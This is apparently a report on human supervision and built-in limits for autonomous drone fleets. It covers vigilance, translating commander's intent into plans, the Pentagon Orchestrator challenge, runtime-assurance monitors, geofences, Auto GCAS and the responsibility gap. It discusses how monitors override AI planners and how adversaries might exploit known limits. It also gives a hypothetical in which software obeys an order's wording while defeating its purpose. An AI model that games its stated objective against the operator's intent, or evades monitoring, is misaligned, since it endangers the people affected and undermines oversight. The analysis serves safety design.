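The performance of Mackworth's watchers declined within half an hour, which is a reason to keep turns at the screen short. European rules for airport security normally limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray images before a break. Laboratory studies have found that rest restores some of the lost performance, though none of this work shows that a rested person trusts a machine any less. A supervisor starting a shift also knows little at first about what the drones are doing, so a unit that rotates people every 20 minutes needs a good handover or overlapping shifts.

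It is hard to make the work less dull. The university tutors whom Faas and colleagues followed disliked how repetitive their reviews were. The researchers changed the software so that tutors could filter the conversations and share findings with each other. The tutors found the work more stimulating with the filter and valued the contact, but they still doubted whether the work mattered. The study recorded how the tutors felt about the work and did not count the errors they caught. It does suggest that telling supervisors what happened after they intervened would be an easy improvement.

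Mitchell and colleagues also recommend staff rotation, deliberate pauses and training in recognising fatigue. Their paper is a position paper, and the case for combining these measures rests on older research into the individual measures.

### Counting the errors stopped

The number that matters is the share of planted errors that supervisors stop before they take effect. It is a product of four others:

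share stopped = attention × doubt × information × time

To stop a machine error, a supervisor must look at the wrong action (attention), question it (doubt), be able to tell that it is wrong (information), and intervene while there is still time (time). If the chance of completing each step, given the ones before it, is 90 per cent, the supervisor stops about 66 per cent of errors. Improving only one step often disappoints because errors still get through at the others. Perfect attention, for example, would raise the figure only to 73 per cent.

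Testers could estimate each part separately. An eye tracker can show whether the supervisor looked at the target, and the system's log shows when they pressed stop. Immediately afterwards, testers can ask whether the supervisor suspected anything and what they would have needed to know. The planted errors should be about as rare as real ones. Some should trigger no alert, and testers should also count the correct actions that supervisors cancel, as in a test of how many drones one person can supervise.

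A convincing result takes many trials. If supervisors stop all 20 of 20 planted errors, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To show that it is below 1 per cent, they would have to stop about 300 in a row. At one planted error per eight-hour shift, the test would take 300 shifts, which a large force could spread over many crews and complete in a few months. Half the crews could work with approval and half with a veto, on the same errors, to measure how much protection the approval step adds.

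## Whether a machine can carry out what a person intended

A supervisor has fewer errors to catch if the machine starts with the right plan. The right plan matters even more when people set goals and limits in advance, because nobody may be able to correct a misunderstanding once the drones lose radio contact. Armies have long had the same problem with human subordinates, and they address it through the commander's intent.

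### Commander's intent between people

In US Army doctrine, a commander's intent states why the operation is happening (the purpose), what the force as a whole must do (the key tasks), and how things should stand when it is over (the end state). Subordinates choose the method. The Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent* explains that the purpose matters most when the plan fails, because it still guides people after the tasks have changed.

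In July 1943, high winds scattered American paratroopers across Sicily, many of them far from their objectives. They knew their job was to keep enemy reserves away from the landing beaches, so small groups from different units attacked whatever enemy forces they met, although nobody had ordered those particular attacks.

A statement of intent can be short because the listener fills in the rest. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say this style of command depends on mutual trust and on a thorough understanding of the intent at every level. The U.S. Army's *An Approach to Rapid Company and Platoon Planning* tells units to rehearse battle drills, or "plays", so that a commander under time pressure need not explain what 1st Platoon does if 2nd Platoon meets the enemy. Soldiers also have common sense. A lieutenant ordered to reach a bridge quickly will not drive through a column of refugees to save four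 minutes, even if nobody has forbidden it.

People often misread each other's intentions. In research published in 2000, the US Army officer Lawrence Shattuck gave company commanders an order from their own battalion commander, described unexpected events and asked what they would do. Their answers matched what the battalion commander wanted only about a third of the time. A fair test of a machine would therefore compare it with human subordinates rather than expect perfect understanding.

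### From an order to a flight plan

Suppose a rescue coordinator tells a fleet of drones, "Find the missing boat off this coast within 40 minutes, and keep out of the bird reserve."

The software first has to parse the order. It identifies an object (a boat), an area, a deadline and an exclusion. It must also resolve ambiguities, such as whether the 40 minutes start now or at launch, and whether "keep out" applies at every altitude.

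Next, the machine turns the order into tasks. If the search area is a strip of sea 20 kilometres long and 1.5 kilometres wide, and the reserve takes up 3 of its 30 square kilometres, 27 square kilometres are left to search. A drone that flies at 15 metres per second and films a band 200 metres wide covers 0.18 square kilometres a minute.

The software then assigns drones and checks the plan against the deadline:

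time needed = time to reach the area + area ÷ (number of drones × area each covers per minute)

If the drones take 4 minutes to reach the area, four of them need 41.5 minutes, which is too long. Five need 34 minutes. The software reads this plan back to the coordinator and, if the coordinator agrees, launches five drones.

The software may also have to replan in flight. Suppose the middle drone fails 20 minutes after launch, with 2.5 square kilometres of its section left to search. If its two neighbours split the remainder, they finish after 41 minutes and miss the deadline. If the software shifts all the boundaries so that the four remaining drones share the extra work equally, they finish after about 37.5 minutes.

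All of this is geometry and arithmetic, which computers do faster and more accurately than a coordinator with a chart. It is harder to judge whether the plan does what the coordinator wanted.

### Obeying the words and missing the purpose

Suppose one of the drones finds the boat after 12 minutes, upside down and empty. The order was to find the boat, so the software marks the task complete and recalls the fleet. The two people who were aboard are in the water a kilometre downwind. The drones met the deadline, stayed out of the reserve and found the boat. The coordinator wanted to find the people but never said so, because any coastguard crew would have understood that.

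Stating the purpose, "so that the lifeboat can pick up the crew", would probably have kept the drones searching. It would not have settled what to do when the purpose conflicts with a constraint. If the current is carrying the survivors into the reserve, a human pilot would ask permission to follow them, or just go, because nobody meant the rule about nesting birds to outweigh two lives. But software that breaks any constraint for a good enough purpose would be dangerous, since the next exclusion might protect the approach to an airport. The coordinator therefore has to say which limits are absolute, and the software should ask about the others while it can still reach someone. (Making a drone obey an absolute limit in flight is a separate engineering problem.)

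A readback catches such mistakes only if it covers what the software added to the order. Repeating "search for boat, avoid reserve" would give the coordinator no new information. A better readback would be: "Five drones, 34 minutes. The search ends when a drone finds a boat. Nobody will search the reserve, which is a tenth of the area." The coordinator could correct the rule for ending the search in a few seconds, and the statement about the reserve would stop anyone from later taking "boat not found" to mean that the whole coast was clear.

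### Plays, formal languages and language models

Engineers have four main ways to turn intent into instructions: plays, formal mission languages, weighted objectives and language models. In 2007 Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed that operators delegate to automation much as a coach calls a play, by choosing a prepared plan and filling in some blanks. To find the missing boat, the coordinator would choose "coastal search" and enter the area, the deadline and the reserve. The operator can leave the details to the software or adjust them.

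Because designers write plays in advance, they can test each one and ask rescue crews what is missing. Someone would probably have pointed out that the search for survivors must continue after a drone finds an empty boat. The approach is weaker in an emergency that no play fits, because a hurried operator may call the closest one and hope it works.

A formal mission language states the order as logic that software can check. In temporal logic, which describes what must hold over time, the coordinator's order might read:

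always (no drone in the reserve) AND within 40 minutes (a drone has found the boat)

Given an accurate model of the drones and the weather, a program can prove that a plan satisfies this formula, or that no plan can satisfy it. But the program would also approve the plan that abandons the crew, because the formula contains no requirement about them.

Weighted objectives let the software trade one goal against another, as David Omand proposes for strikes. Suppose a plan's score is 100 points times the chance of finding the crew, minus 5 points for each minute over the reserve. A detour that runs four minutes over the reserve and raises the chance by 30 percentage points gains 30 points and loses 20, so the drone flies it. If the coordinator had set the penalty at 10 points a minute, the detour would lose 40 points and the drone would not fly it. The software can find the plan with the highest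 score, but it can't tell whether the coordinator would still accept that penalty if it meant leaving two people to drown.

Language models accept almost any spoken or typed order, including an explanation of its purpose. They also supply some of the common sense that the other methods lack. A good model would very likely infer that a search for a missing boat is meant to find the people on board. But nobody can prove that it will make this inference every time, and a slightly different wording may produce a different plan.

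| Method | What a person can express | What software can check | How the boat search could still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays | Tasks that designers foresaw, with some adjustment | That the details are complete and within tested ranges | No play fits the situation |
| Formal language | Goals, limits and deadlines in exact terms | Whether the plan meets every stated condition | The formula leaves out the crew |
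| Weighted objectives | How much one goal matters against another | Which plan scores highest | The weights are wrong |
| Language model | Almost anything, including purpose | Little, unless another program checks its output | The model misreads the order |

Designers can combine these methods. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model translates a person's intent into an internal language whose entries carry types and units. A separate rules engine checks each consequential action against hard limits and can veto it. Grosvenor and colleagues would let language models help people state what they want, but not make consequential safety decisions. The company that builds GURU wrote the paper, and the teams of up to 200 aircraft that GURU coordinated were simulated.

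In the boat search, such a rules engine would keep a drone out of the reserve and prevent mix-ups between feet and metres. It would not detect that the language model had written "find boat" and left out the crew. The engine compares actions with the written record, not with what the coordinator intended, so the coordinator still has to check the translation.

### How often language-directed drones succeed

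A drone that steers by its camera and a written instruction often gets lost, even in simulation, and more often when the instruction is vague. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Speaking the Navigator's Language* by giving the same navigation software different descriptions of the same 203 simulated flights. They counted a flight as successful if the drone ended within 20 metres of its goal.

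The software succeeded on 31 per cent of flights when given detailed instructions from the dataset it had learned from. A typical instruction gave a turn, a distance and the colour and shape of the target building. Sixteen people then wrote their own instructions, such as "Fly toward the building ahead," for the same drone, routes and destinations, and the success rate fell to 11 per cent.

TGIT (Trajectory-Grounded Instruction Translator) leaves the navigator unchanged and adds a second model that uses the camera images to rewrite a vague instruction as a detailed one before the navigator receives it. The data gathered to train this translator consisted of 100 cases in which the navigator had succeeded with a detailed instruction but failed with a shortened version. For each training case, the translator wrote three candidate instructions, and the navigator flew all of them in the simulator.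 The training rewarded wordings that got the drone to its goal, or at least closer. Because human-written instructions are expensive to collect, a language model produced the shortened instructions to imitate them.

| Instruction | Success in the scene used for training | Success in scenes new to the navigator |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed, from the dataset | 31.0% | 11.4% |
| Shortened by a language model | 15.3% | 5.0% |
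| Shortened, then rewritten by TGIT | 37.9% | 20.8% |
| Written by people | 11.3% | Not tested |
| Written by people, then rewritten by TGIT | 32.5% | Not tested |

TGIT more than doubled the success rate on short instructions, raising it above the rate for detailed ones. But its best result, 38 per cent, came from the scene that supplied its training cases, and it succeeded only about a fifth of the time in new scenes. The last figure in the table needs some caution because the paper's discussion calls TGIT's performance on human instructions "unmeasured".

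Two other navigators did much worse. In new scenes, TGIT raised one from 0 to 3.6 per cent, and the other failed every flight with or without it. Chen and colleagues conclude that translation can only bring out skills a navigator already has.

The results are better evidence about these navigators than about language models in general. The translator was a small open model, far weaker than the best systems of late 2026, and even a perfect translation would not help a navigator that gets lost. The test also resembles only part of a rescue. In a coastal search, a drone can fly by map coordinates, which an ordinary autopilot follows reliably once software has worked out the route. The drone has to steer by camera when the order refers to something it must recognise, such as "the red-roofed boathouse", or when it loses satellite navigation.

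Software that plans on a map does better, but not perfectly. In 2025 Oleg Sautenkov and colleagues tested UAV-VLA, which turns a written request and a satellite image into a flight plan. Its routes differed in length by 22 per cent from those a person drew, and it misplaced the objects it was meant to visit by 34 metres on average. A location error that large might not matter when photographing a field, but it would when dropping a medical kit beside a cliff.

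These results all come from simulators and maps. The evidence from real vehicles is mostly demonstrations. Flaherty reports in *Swarm control* that Scout AI, an American company, has had a ground robot and several drones carry out a typed objective without scripts or manual intervention. A successful demonstration shows that a task is possible, but the success rate can't be calculated without knowing the number of attempts. Wind, glare and radio delay could make a system perform worse outdoors than in a simulator.

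### The Pentagon's Orchestrator challenge

The largest public attempt to command drones by stating intent is the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge, which the Pentagon opened on 13 January 2026, as announced in the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). It offers companies up to $100 million in prizes for software that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions for a mixed fleet of air, ground and sea vehicles. Earlier Navy tests were much simpler. One used about a dozen boats in very basic manoeuvres, and another flew choreographed drones, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge*.

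Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who then led one of the organisations running the challenge, wanted commanders to use "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". That list covers most of an intent but leaves out the purpose, which the order to find the boat also lacked.

The sample orders in the January guidance are also more modest than the announcement. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* quotes one that reads "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", a formation command that gives no reason for the formation. Another is to hold position and save battery "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo", which requires some judgement about what counts as a threat. But a company could pass both without showing that its software understands intent.

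Other requirements are more demanding. The software has to work over intermittent links, and may eventually have to run without access to the cloud. It must also show operators realistically whether they can reach their vehicles, "preventing false assumptions of control". This is a good requirement, because an operator who believes a veto will get through may launch drones they would otherwise have held back. The fleet must also stay within constraints set by the operator, according to NextGen Defense.

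DroneDJ (2026) reported in February that the challenge has five phases, starting with software alone and ending with live demonstrations. Later phases include sharing information about targets and, finally, what the Pentagon calls "launch to termination". Companies that fail a phase drop out.

OpenAI has partnered with two of the competing companies, according to anonymous sources in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). Two of the sources said its technology would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions and would have no part in targeting. But a translation error could still affect what the drones target. If a commander says "hold fire on the northern group" and the translation drops "northern", the targeting software may work perfectly and still follow the wrong order.

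Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) summarises the Pentagon's 19 November announcement that the programme had advanced. Evaluators tested the entries live and considered whether each one reduced the operator's workload and could integrate different kinds of vehicle, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*. The Pentagon will publish the results only when the challenge ends. It has not yet said how many orders the software misunderstood, how many vehicles one operator handled, or whether anyone compared the plans with what the operators had wanted.

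Rewarding software only for keeping its operator's workload low is risky, because software that never asks questions will do well even when an order is ambiguous and it should have asked. For example, the coordinator whose drones came home after 12 minutes had little work to do.

The Pentagon is already building other purchases around the Orchestrator. In a contest for armed drone boats, with entries due on 29 November, it asks for boats that are compatible with the Orchestrator and have a human in the loop to arm, fire and abort, according to ExecutiveGov's *DIU Opens SWAP-USV Sprint 2 for Maritime Counter-Air Systems*. A misunderstood order could still send a boat to the wrong place, but the boat could not fire without someone's approval. The programme is also close to the planned Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent reports that Max Strasiser, who spoke for the Orchestrator in November,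 helps lead the team setting up the command, which still needs authorisation from Congress.

### Testing whether a plan matches the intent

The most direct test would be to have people who did not build the system judge whether its plan matches what the commander meant. Before seeing any plan, the commander would write the order and, separately, a private note describing what would count as success and failure. The software and an experienced human staff would each produce a plan from the order alone. Independent operators would then read the note and judge both plans without knowing who or what had produced them. At least two operators should judge each plan, because if they often disagree, the order was probably unclear to everyone.

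Some of the orders should leave out something important, as the order to find the boat did. Testers would count how often the software asked about the missing information, how often it guessed correctly, and how often its plan followed the wording of the order but defeated its purpose. They should also count needless questions, since a system that asks about everything saves no time. Halfway through the test, they could introduce a surprise, as Shattuck did, and check whether the new plan still served the original purpose.

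A separate test would check whether the readback makes the plan clear to the commander. After reading it, the commander would predict what the drones will do in several situations, such as finding an empty boat or losing their link. If the predictions are wrong, the commander has approved a plan without understanding it.

Flight tests should come last and should separate failures in translating the order from failures in navigation. Chen and colleagues did this by flying the same routes with both detailed and vague instructions. If a drone fails only with the vague instructions, the translation is at fault, and if it fails with both, the navigator is. Comparing a system with human staff also takes many trials. If 90 plans out of 100 matched the intent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 82 to 95 per cent, so it would take several hundred orders to distinguish that system from a human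 staff who managed 85.

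## Whether built-in limits keep fast machines safe

A drone that misunderstands its orders can still stay out of a bird reserve or a no-fire area if separate software enforces the boundary. In what engineers call runtime assurance, a simple, trusted monitor overrides a complex controller that is about to break a safety limit. It has a strong record with limits on height and distance, but nobody has shown that it works for a limit such as "do not attack civilians".

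### How the override works

The monitor has to act before the drone reaches the limit, because a vehicle is safe only if it can keep obeying the limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains this with the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time.

The best-known design, Simplex, combines a complex controller with a monitor and a simple backup controller. Suppose a drone's planning software sends the command "keep flying north at 20 metres per second". The monitor calculates where the drone would be a tenth of a second later and simulates the backup controller braking to a hover from that point. If the drone would stop inside the boundary, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise, the backup takes over and brakes immediately, while there is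 still room to stop.

The monitor does not need information about why the planner selected a route north. Monitoring is therefore no harder when the planner is a huge AI model, and designers can replace the planner without verifying the monitor again. The planner can even be a person.

The backup manoeuvre has to end somewhere the vehicle can safely remain. A quadcopter can hover, but a fixed-wing drone needs enough room to circle. Designers must also decide when the monitor should return control to the planner. If it does so as soon as the drone is safe, a faulty planner may fly the drone straight at the boundary again, so some systems keep the backup active until the danger has clearly passed or a person resets them.

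ASTM International's standard F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), covers this kind of system. The complex part can be almost anything that has not passed the usual aviation checks, including machine-learning software or components made for cars. The monitor, the switch, the backup and the software that screens incoming data must all meet a level of assurance that depends on the danger. The monitor's trigger is set inside the true limit, and any crossing of the true limit counts as a failure.

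ASTM counts a situation as covered only if the monitor can detect the problem and a backup can deal with it. If a monitor can detect ice on the wings but no backup can fly an iced-up drone, icing is not covered. Its standard also lets a person act as the backup, but the system must then allow for human reaction time.

Runtime assurance adds parts that can fail and that an enemy can attack. Hobbs and colleagues advise against it where a simple controller could do the whole job, and they do not think it justifies using a main controller that nobody has reason to trust.

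### Control barrier functions

Simplex can switch abruptly from full speed to full braking, which wears out motors and alarms passengers. A control barrier function restricts the planner's commands more gradually. It is a formula for the safety margin, which is positive while the drone has room to spare and zero at the last point where full braking would still work. In its simplest form, the rule is:

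rate of change of the margin + k × margin ≥ 0

The margin may shrink, but it must shrink more slowly as it approaches zero, and at zero it may not shrink at all. The larger the number k, the later the software intervenes and the harder it brakes.

Suppose the margin is the distance to a boundary minus the distance the drone needs to brake. A drone flying at 20 metres per second that can slow by 5 metres per second each second needs 40 metres. If k is 0.5 per second, the rule gives:

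| Distance to the boundary | Margin | What the drone may do |
|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 60 metres | Speed up, but at no more than half the rate at which it can brake |
| 80 metres | 40 metres | Hold its speed or slow down |
| 60 metres | 20 metres | Brake at half strength or harder |
| 40 metres | 0 metres | Brake at full strength |

Each row is for a drone still flying at 20 metres per second. In practice, the rule would already have slowed it before it reached 40 metres. At every moment, the software issues the permitted command closest to the planner's, so it leaves the planner's commands unchanged when they keep the drone well inside the boundary.

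Researchers disagree about whether barrier functions prevent the rapid switching, or "chatter", seen in Simplex. Hobbs and colleagues present them as a solution, but *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) finds chatter in barrier-function filters too. Because these filters must also solve an optimisation problem during flight, the paper favours Simplex for devices with little computing power, which would include many small drones.

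Both methods depend on an accurate model of the drone. Designers can require the rule to hold in every gust up to a chosen strength, but a stronger gust could still carry the drone over the boundary.

### A geofence in metres

A geofence is a boundary on a map that the drone's software enforces. The backup has to start braking some distance inside it:

margin = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate) + position error

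Suppose a drone flies at 20 metres per second, its software reacts in 0.2 seconds, it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, and its estimated position may be wrong by 10 metres. It travels 4 metres before it starts to brake and 40 metres while braking. Adding the 10 metres of error gives a margin of 54 metres.

At 40 metres per second the margin is 178 metres, because doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance. Human reaction time would matter even more. A drone flying at 20 metres per second that waited 12.5 seconds for a supervisor, the time in the FAA's collision-avoidance sequence, would need a margin of 300 metres.

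Jamming enlarges the position error. If the drone's estimate drifts by 10 metres a minute, as in the earlier village example, the margin increases from 54 metres to 104 after five minutes and 204 after fifteen. Inside a square geofence 500 metres across, the usable area would shrink from 392 metres across to 92 after fifteen minutes, and to nothing after about twenty. The drone therefore has to land or start for home well before then.

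The calculation works only if the drone's estimate of its own error is accurate. An enemy who transmits false satellite signals could make the drone's position estimate wrong by 300 metres while its software still reported an error of 10 metres. ASTM's standard calls for checking that independent measurements agree. If the satellite position suddenly jumps 300 metres while the motion sensors show steady flight, the software can reject the new position. A false signal that moves the position slowly is harder to detect because it looks like ordinary drift.

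Two limits can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft about to hit the ground and cross a geofence at the same time. If separate systems enforce the two limits, the aircraft might pull up first and so cross the geofence. Putting the ground first is sensible for most geofences, but perhaps not for one along a hostile border. A combined system could look for a manoeuvre that satisfies both limits, but would take much more time and money to develop.

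### The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System

The US Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, has the strongest record of a machine acting faster than a pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed him three times to pull out. At about the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the jet level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

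The instructor noticed the problem in time and knew what to do, but could only talk to a man who was unconscious. Only the automatic system could intervene. A supervisor on the loop needs a working control to do the same.

Auto GCAS uses navigation data, a stored terrain map and a model of the aircraft's performance to predict where an automatic recovery would take the jet. If the predicted path comes within a safety buffer of the terrain, the system starts the recovery. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the manoeuvre is always a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. A single familiar manoeuvre is easier to verify than one worked out afresh each time, and pilots trust it more readily.

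The designers' priorities, in order, were to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. Preventing collisions came last because an unnecessary pull-up can itself be dangerous. One pilot also told researchers that a single false alarm would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, which would leave them without its protection. The system therefore stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and whenever equipment it depends on has failed. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, turn the system off, or choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying.

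To avoid interfering, the system had to act later than an alert pilot would. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at different speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers used these reactions to set a threshold of 1.5 seconds. If the system waits until less than 1.5 seconds remain before a recovery would start too late to clear the ground, an alert pilot should already have pulled up.

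The system has saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, according to the latest official count in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop it, counts 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Flying a working aircraft into the ground causes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of those accidents, but the counts of saves leave out any crashes it failed to prevent. The US Navy has also decided to install it on its F/A-18 Super Hornets and EA-18 Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

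This record supports automatic limits, but it comes from a favourable setting. The ground does not move and is not disguised, and almost everyone agrees that a pilot should not hit it. If Auto GCAS shuts itself off after a fault, a pilot is still there to fly the aircraft. An armed drone that has lost its link has no pilot, so it needs to hold fire if the equipment that enforces its limits fails. Its priorities would also have to be different, since protecting a hospital matters more than never interrupting an attack.

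### The X-62A's flights

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified for testing flight software. AI software first flew it in December 2022, as part of a DARPA programme. By September 2023 the team had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. That month the AI flew practice dogfights against a human-piloted F-16, and the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

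If the aircraft exceeds set flight limits, it can disconnect experimental software and return control to a pilot. Training rules kept the jets a minimum distance apart and above a minimum height. Safety pilots on board could also switch the AI off, but DARPA said in April 2024 that they had not needed to during the dogfights. The following month, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the aircraft while AI flew it.

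These flights are good evidence that AI can fly demanding manoeuvres inside enforced limits. They also show that runtime assurance lets engineers keep changing the AI without changing the protection around it. But they are weak evidence for removing the people. Twenty-one flights are too few to establish a low accident rate, particularly when the software kept changing, and a safety pilot was ready to intervene, though never had to. The AI also fired no live weapons and did not have to decide whether the other jet was an enemy.

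### Limits that need interpretation

A drone can check some limits by measuring something. Others require it to interpret what it sees.

| Limit | What the drone needs to know | A possible safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| Stay inside the boundary | Its position | Brake 54 metres early |
| Stay below 120 metres | Its height | Level off at 110 metres |
| Stay below 20 metres per second | Its speed | Slow down at 18 |
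| Stop attacking at 14:40 | The time | Start no attack after 14:38 |
| Do not attack civilians | What each person is doing, and why | None in any obvious unit |
| Attack only hostile vehicles | Who is using each vehicle, and for what | None in any obvious unit |
| Cause only proportionate harm | The likely deaths and the military advantage | Depends on how people value each |

Engineers can measure a height sensor's usual error and add a suitable margin, but they can't do the same for software that identifies civilians. The software may give a probability, but that probability comes from its training images and may be badly wrong for clothing or behaviour that those images did not include. An enemy also has a reason to look like a civilian. Two experienced lawyers may disagree about whether an attack is proportionate even after seeing all the evidence.

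Simplex also depends on the monitor being much simpler than the controller it checks. A few lines of arithmetic can show that a drone is about to cross a boundary. But a monitor would need image software about as complex as the targeting software to recognise that a man carrying a long object is a farmer, and the monitor itself would then need checking. Grosvenor and colleagues avoid this problem in GURU by giving the final decision to validated physics models, but there is no equivalent model of hostile intent.

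A second AI model can still help if its mistakes are different from the first model's. Ghanem proposes measuring this by dividing the share of the first model's errors that the checker misses by the share it misses of errors that someone else planted. Suppose targeting software mislabels one vehicle in 100, and the checker misses 10 per cent of planted errors. If the two models' errors were independent, one vehicle in 1,000 would be mislabelled and missed by the checker. But if they learned from the same pictures, the checker might miss 60 per cent of the first model's errors, and the figure would be six in 1,000. Ghanem's ratio would then be 6, where 1 means that the errors are independent. He devised it for AI that writes and checks software, but testers could apply it to two image recognisers.

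Michael Carey argues in the Lieber Institute's article that engineers already build life-saving military drones with limits that hold "regardless of received instructions", and that building such limits into weapons follows existing practice. He is right about limits on place and time, but enforcing the boundary of a cell on one of his maps does not identify the people inside it.

One practical compromise is to replace an interpretive limit, such as "do not attack civilians", with a stricter one that a drone can measure, such as "do not attack within 500 metres of a building" or "attack only objects flying faster than 50 metres per second". The drone can enforce these rules well, but people must judge how closely the rules match what they care about. The building rule would spare many military targets and still fail to protect a family on an open road. The speed rule would protect people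 on foot but not an airliner. Such rules work best when almost nothing innocent fits the description, as with a small object diving steeply at a warship.

### Harmless steps that add up to harm

A monitor that approves each command separately can miss harm that builds up from individually harmless steps. Burak Oktenli warned about this problem in a Modern War Institute article, where he describes machines that string together hundreds of small decisions a minute.

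Designers can easily fix some of these cases by limiting the total instead of each step. A rule that no single move may exceed 10 metres would still let a drone reach a border in a hundred moves, but a required minimum distance from the border would stop it. Designers can also limit the total number of shots, the time spent over a village or the number of drones in one place.

A limit on total strikes is harder to enforce across a fleet that has lost contact. Suppose 20 drones may carry out at most five strikes between them. If the links fail and each drone counts only its own strikes, each could carry out five, for a total of 100. Before launch, the commander could instead give five of the drones permission for one strike each. The fleet would then stay within the limit, but those five drones might not be the ones that find the targets.

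Tracking totals does not help with a harm that nobody thought to measure. Ten drones might each photograph a different street for a good reason, but their combined pictures might reveal where an informant lives. Somebody has to consider, before or during the mission, what all the permitted steps could lead to together.

### Fast systems that react to each other

Machines can also create a danger together even when each obeys its own limits. Suppose two drones fly head-on at 20 metres per second, and each one's monitor treats the other drone as a stationary obstacle. Each monitor triggers braking when the drones are 54 metres apart, which would be enough if the other drone were stationary. But each drone needs 44 metres to react and stop, so together they need 88. They collide at a combined speed of about 26 metres per second, even though both monitors worked as intended.

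When two airliners are on a collision course, their anti-collision systems coordinate by exchanging messages, so that one tells its pilots to climb and the other to descend. Opposing armies' drones have no such arrangement, and each side has a reason to keep its rules secret.

Such reactions spread quickly through the US stock market on 6 May 2010, after a fund's program began selling about $4.1 billion of share-index futures at a rate tied to trading volume, without regard to price. According to the American regulators' report, high-speed traders bought some of these contracts and rapidly resold them to one another. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, mostly within minutes. Then the futures exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

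Regulators later introduced halts for individual shares and revised the halts for the whole market, which now apply when the S&P 500 index falls by 7, 13 or 20 per cent in a day. But halts can have side effects. On 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 halts in individual shares and funds made it harder for traders to work out what some funds were worth.

A market halt works because an exchange can stop all trading at once. Nobody has that power over two armies, but either side could limit its own drones. A border drone might be allowed to return fire once and then have to withdraw until a person approves more. The software can count shots reliably, and the limit would slow an escalation even if the other side had no such rule. The side with the rule may lose some drones as a result.

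### Tests for relying on limits alone

Since the monitor should work whatever the planner does, testers should test it with a planner that tries to break the limits. This planner could fly the drone at the boundary from every angle, at full speed and in strong winds, in millions of simulated flights. Real flights would then check whether the simulation was accurate. Testers should also jam and falsify the navigation signals, disable sensors, and create situations in which two limits conflict.

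Successful tests alone cannot establish the very low failure rates that aviation expects. Before Auto GCAS entered service, the Air Force recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. The true failure rate could still have been as high as one in 560 recoveries, at 95 per cent confidence. Civil aviation's standard for the most serious failures is less than one in a billion flight hours. To demonstrate that through test flights alone, one aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 340,000 years without such a failure.

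Designers therefore also need mathematical proof that the monitor, the switch and the backup work under stated conditions. The main reason to keep those parts simple is that it makes such a proof feasible. The proof has to cover the software as well as the design, and testers have to check that the proof's assumptions about wind, braking and sensor errors hold in the field.

Tests should also count unnecessary interventions, because crews may switch off a system that keeps interrupting them. When testing a group of drones, testers should fly models from different makers together and pit them against opponents who know the built-in limits and try to exploit them.

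Even a monitor that never fails enforces only the limits people gave it. To find what those limits miss, testers could fly real missions with the limits active and a supervisor who can still stop the drone, and record each time the supervisor rightly stops an action the limits allowed. If supervisors did so in 4 of 10,000 missions, and caught two thirds of the errors testers planted, the limits probably allowed about six mistakes, all of which would have gone ahead without a supervisor.

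Wasting six medical kits in 10,000 drone missions over empty moorland would be a small loss if rescues were faster, but the same number of mistakes by drones carrying missiles over villages could mean six attacks on civilians. Testers would also have trouble counting these mistakes, since they would first have to agree on which attacks were wrong.

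## Who is accountable when no one approves each action

A drone can kill civilians while obeying every limit people set for it, in an attack that nobody approved and perhaps nobody could have stopped. Some philosophers conclude that no one can fairly be held accountable for such deaths, and that armies should therefore not use these weapons. Critics reply that several people made decisions that led to the attack, and that investigators can judge each of them.

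### The responsibility gap

The term comes from Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). His argument has four steps:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator answers for normal use. The manufacturer answers if the machine does something else.
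3. A machine that learns during use changes the rules it follows, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict everything it will do.
4. Nobody therefore has enough control over some of its actions to be responsible for them.

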